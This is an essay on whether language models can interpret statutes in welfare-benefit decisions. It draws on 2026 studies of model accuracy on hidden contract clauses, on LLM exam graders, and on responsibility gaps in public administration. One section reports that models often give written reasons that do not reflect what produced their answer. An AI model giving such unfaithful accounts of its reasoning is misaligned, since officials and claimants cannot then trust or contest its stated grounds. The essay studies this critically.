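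This is Bull's 1964 argument applied to a chatbot. The prompt also gave the court unusually plain evidence of motive, so an agency may decide to keep its prompts secret. One of the DOGE staff, asked about a cancelled documentary on Jewish women's slave labour in the Holocaust, defended the cancellation on the grounds that the film focused on Jewish cultures and women's voices. A person answered for that interpretation only when questioned in a lawsuit.

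The ruling settles less when the prompt doesn't interpret the statute. If Marta's office had typed, "Decide whether the claimant and any other adult live together as a household," it would still be responsible for the decision. But nobody there would have a criterion to defend, because the prompt only passes the statutory question to the model.

### How well the models read

Whether that matters depends partly on how good the readings are. Earlier tests were discouraging. *Prompting from the bench* (2025) gave models questions about ordinary meaning that researchers had already put to people, and the models' answers correlated at most moderately with people's answers. This is evidence against Newsom's hope that a model could stand in for a survey. In *Large Language Models for Legal Interpretation?*, Waldon, Schneider and colleagues advise lawyers not to accept a chatbot's reading of a text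 without checking it.

Other critics went further and argued that no experiment could show that a model interprets correctly, because nobody has access to the true meaning of a legal text. Arbel and Hoffman (2026), in *Generative Gap Filling*, avoided this problem for contracts. They hid one clause in real signed agreements and asked readers to predict what it provided. The parties had written the clause, so there was a right answer.

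One contract was between a talent agency and a rapper, and two others concerned a law firm's fee and an order for plastic bottles. In the rapper's case, he or she slipped, got hurt and canceled the show, and readers chose among four answers on whether the agency still earned its commission. The hidden clause gave the agency its commission unless the agency's gross negligence had caused the cancellation. The readers were 465 members of the public, 77 law students, 48 lawyers and judges with a median of 18.5 years in practice, and six language models that each took the test 20 times. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

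The public chose correctly 55% of the time, the lawyers and judges 59% and the models 88%. The models' scores ranged from 70% for GLM 5.1 to 100% for Claude Opus 4.6. Arbel and Hoffman then tested the same models on 119 recent commercial contracts, and the models scored 87%. Companies had filed most of these contracts after two of the models finished training.

The models chose correctly 94% of the time when the hidden clause followed the usual practice or the legal default, but 60% of the time when the parties had agreed to something unusual. All six models got the same five contracts wrong. An audit, itself done with a model's help, classed all five hidden clauses as the reverse of a common default.

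Suppose an office has 10,000 disputed claims, of which 1,000 fall under a provision that departs from the usual pattern, and the model's error rates on contracts hold for these claims. The model would get about 576 of the 9,000 ordinary claims wrong and about 402 of the unusual ones, so a tenth of the claimants would bear about two-fifths of the errors. Claimants under a statute that defines "household" more narrowly than other benefit laws do would be in that tenth. Human officials have the same weakness, though. The lawyers did worse than the public on the bottle contract, mostly because they expected the standard arrangement.

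The wording of the question still mattered in 2026. In a further test on 145 contracts, the models answered whether party A should win and, in a separate session, whether party B should. The two answers were consistent about 85% of the time. In the other cases, the result depended on which party the question asked about. An office that asks "Is there a ground for ending this supplement?" may therefore get a different answer from one that asks "Is she still entitled to it?"

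These results come from contracts. Arbel and Hoffman think the method might extend to statutes, but they accept that it has little to offer where the parties disagreed or did not want a court to fill the gap. Vague statutory terms often raise the same problem, since legislators leave some terms open on purpose. Researchers could hide the definition of "household" in statutes that have one and see whether models predict it. That would measure how well models predict the definitions legislatures write, but not what a legislature meant when it left the term undefined.

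In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three trained Thai bar examiners and 26 language models graded the same 15 exam answers. All 29 agreed where the grading rules prescribed everything. Where the rules left a point of interpretation open, the examiners split two to one between two coherent readings. Of the 26 models, 22 gave marks in or near the majority's range. None, including the larger and more expensive models, reproduced the third examiner's reading.

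Two examiners against one is weak evidence that the majority was right. If 26 officials had graded the answers, some would probably have sided with the third examiner, and somebody would have noticed that the rules were unclear. Disagreement among officials is unfair to the people it affects, but it is also how a ministry or court learns that a provision's meaning needs to be settled. An office that replaced its officials with any of these models would lose that signal, and adding a second model as a check would probably not restore it.

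### Whether the written reason is the real one

A language model's decision comes with reasons, unlike a learned score such as Marta's 0.69. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it reflects what produced the answer. An unfaithful explanation may still be legally sound, and Tasioulas's phrase "fool's gold" describes it well.

In Arbel and Hoffman's contract experiments, a model's correct answer was poor evidence that its reason was correct. They asked a follow-up question to see whether readers had reached the right answer for the right reason. On the bottle contract, 84 model runs correctly concluded that the buyer had to pay for surplus bottles, but none of them then identified the price set by the hidden clause. Nearly all chose the contract price, which appears prominently in the first section. The models also did better than the human readers at answering both questions correctly,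 with 54% against about 26% across all three contracts.

In another condition, the models received only the contract's title. Accuracy fell from 88% to 68% overall, but it did not fall for the law firm's fee or the bottles. A model given the full fee agreement could have written a careful letter citing the relevant paragraphs, yet it would have picked the same answer without seeing them. Arbel and Hoffman estimate that about two-thirds of the models' success came from general expectations about deals and one-third from the language of the particular contract. A benefit letter might similarly quote Marta's statute but be based mostly on how benefit laws usually work.

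Little evidence so far supports using a second model to check the reasons. *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026) examined software that classifies the outcomes of cases at the European Court of Human Rights. Legal experts disagreed with the passages that explanation methods picked out as the basis for each result. When language models assessed the passages instead, they reached only fair agreement with one of the experts and often contradicted each other on the same document. The sample was only 30 documents and the models were not the strongest of 2026, so the findings justify caution but little more.

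An office can test faithfulness more directly by running the model again on a slightly different file, which it can't do with Lind because she can't forget what she has read. Suppose the letter refuses Marta because Piotr pays half the energy bill, and the office runs her file 100 times and gets 90 refusals. It deletes the energy bill, runs the file another 100 times, and gets 88. It then puts the bill back, changes Piotr's registered address, and gets 12. The bill makes almost no difference and the address makes a large one, so the model is in effect applying the shared-roof reading, much like the old program.

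Removing a fact to see whether a model's decision changes does not always reveal whether that fact mattered. If two facts are each enough for a refusal, removing either one changes nothing. The test also shows only which facts matter, and interpreting the law involves more than that.

Huergo Lora, a Spanish professor of administrative law, suggests that the law can partly avoid responsibility gaps. In *Inteligencia artificial y Administraciones públicas* ("Artificial intelligence and public administrations", 2024), he distinguishes using AI to prepare a decision from using it to justify one. He sees no objection to officials using language models to find and organise information, as they use search engines. But he does not think an authority could legally justify a decision by pointing out that a language model produced it. This is sound, and it means that the reasons in the decision letter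 must justify the decision without reference to the model. Where the law requires the stated reasons to be the real ones, an official must also actually hold them.

### If the model reads as well as Lind

Even if a model interprets "household" as well as a good official does, in both ordinary and unusual cases, much of the worry from the first section remains. Applying the law still requires interpretation, and whoever interprets for the state should still answer for it. The claim that software interprets is easier to accept than it was when people had to write every rule. But the claim that software cannot answer no longer holds in the same way, because a model will reply to Marta's follow-up questions at any hour and more patiently than Lind.

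On one view, only the objection about competence no longer holds. *The Ethics of Automating Legal Actors* lists risks that would remain if models reached human ability: power would concentrate in fewer hands, the legal system would become more brittle, and policymakers would be less accountable. The Thai result gives some support to the concern about brittleness. Tasioulas's point about commitment also applies. If a model's answer to Marta is that lodgers who buy their own food don't count, the next lodger's case is still a new run, perhaps with a different prompt, and nobody has committed to deciding it the same way.

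The opposing view is that a responsibility gap is unimportant if the interpreter is competent and people can check its work. Volokh's test, whether the opinion persuades, supports this view. Arbel and Hoffman would let courts weigh a model's prediction as ordinary evidence that the other side can contest, and they argue that it can serve at least as well as other evidence from outside the text. There is also a moral argument. Despite its objections, *The Ethics of Automating Legal Actors* compares refusing to use the technology at all with refusing to use new medical treatments. If officials misread the statute four times in ten and a model once in ten, a claimant who insists on an answerable official runs a much greater risk of losing money she is owed.

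This is persuasive wherever there is a right answer to check against, as there was for the hidden clause. The two views differ mainly on terms like "household", which were also the problem for Huq's well-calibrated machine. Until a court or the legislature settles what such a term means, a competent reader can only show that several readings are defensible. Choosing one of them for every lodger in the country requires authority, which a system cannot gain by being accurate.

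Of the 2026 papers, *When Does an Interpretation Count as Established?* (Jing, 2026) deals most directly with responsibility for machine-made interpretations, though it is about scholarship in the humanities. Jing imagines a historical report in which every citation is genuine and every fact checks out, but whose central judgement merely repeats another scholar's without testing it against contrary evidence. Jing asks when a community may treat such a text as an established interpretation, and leaves aside whether machines understand anything. Jing also distinguishes this problem from Matthias's responsibility gap, which concerns harm after the event. Jing's concern is the moment when people start to rely on a reading and can find nobody who will explain, revise or withdraw it, which is very close to Marta's complaint.

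Jing sets five conditions for responsibility. The table applies them to two ways of using a language model in a benefit office, an extension that Jing does not make.

| Condition | A model reads the statute afresh for each claim | The head of the agency adopts one reading that a model drafted |
|---|---|---|
| Readers can tell who maintains the judgement | The office as a whole | The head of the agency, by name |
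| That person or body can state the reasons | Each letter has its own, which nobody at the office need share | One set of reasons for all claimants |
| A counterexample can change the judgement | Marta's objection changes her own letter at most | A case like Ana's forces him to revise the reading |
| Someone can downgrade or withdraw it | There is no single reading to withdraw | He withdraws it, and the office reopens the files |
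| Someone bears the consequences | The office pays, and officials can point to the model | The office pays, and he has to explain why |

Jing also describes "standing substitution", an error that agencies could easily make, in which people treat a real success on a limited test as proof of something larger. An agency would make this error if it cited the 88% from the contract study to justify letting a model interpret pension law.

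The right-hand column is more practical than it used to be, because a model can write out three defensible readings of "household" in a minute, with the arguments for each and a list of the claimants who would lose. The head of the agency can then understand the options, choose one and sign it. *A Path Towards Legal Autonomy* (Constant, Westermann and colleagues, 2024) sketches a technical version for self-driving cars, in which a language model turns a provision of the California Vehicle Code into an explicit decision path that the car's software follows step by step. This is meant to let the manufacturer explain each legal step if someone sues. In a benefit office, officials could approve such a path before it decided anything, though they would again be deciding in advance for lodgers they hadn't thought of.

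Letting a model interpret each case afresh creates a risk that the old program didn't pose. That program applied the same wrong 12-month rule until a person changed it. When a vendor replaces its model with a new version, the interpretation of "household" may change overnight for every claimant, without an amendment, a meeting or a change to the office's code. The office could keep a set of test files, including Marta's and Ana's, and run them through the new version before each update. If Marta's result changed, someone would have to decide which interpretation the office will use.
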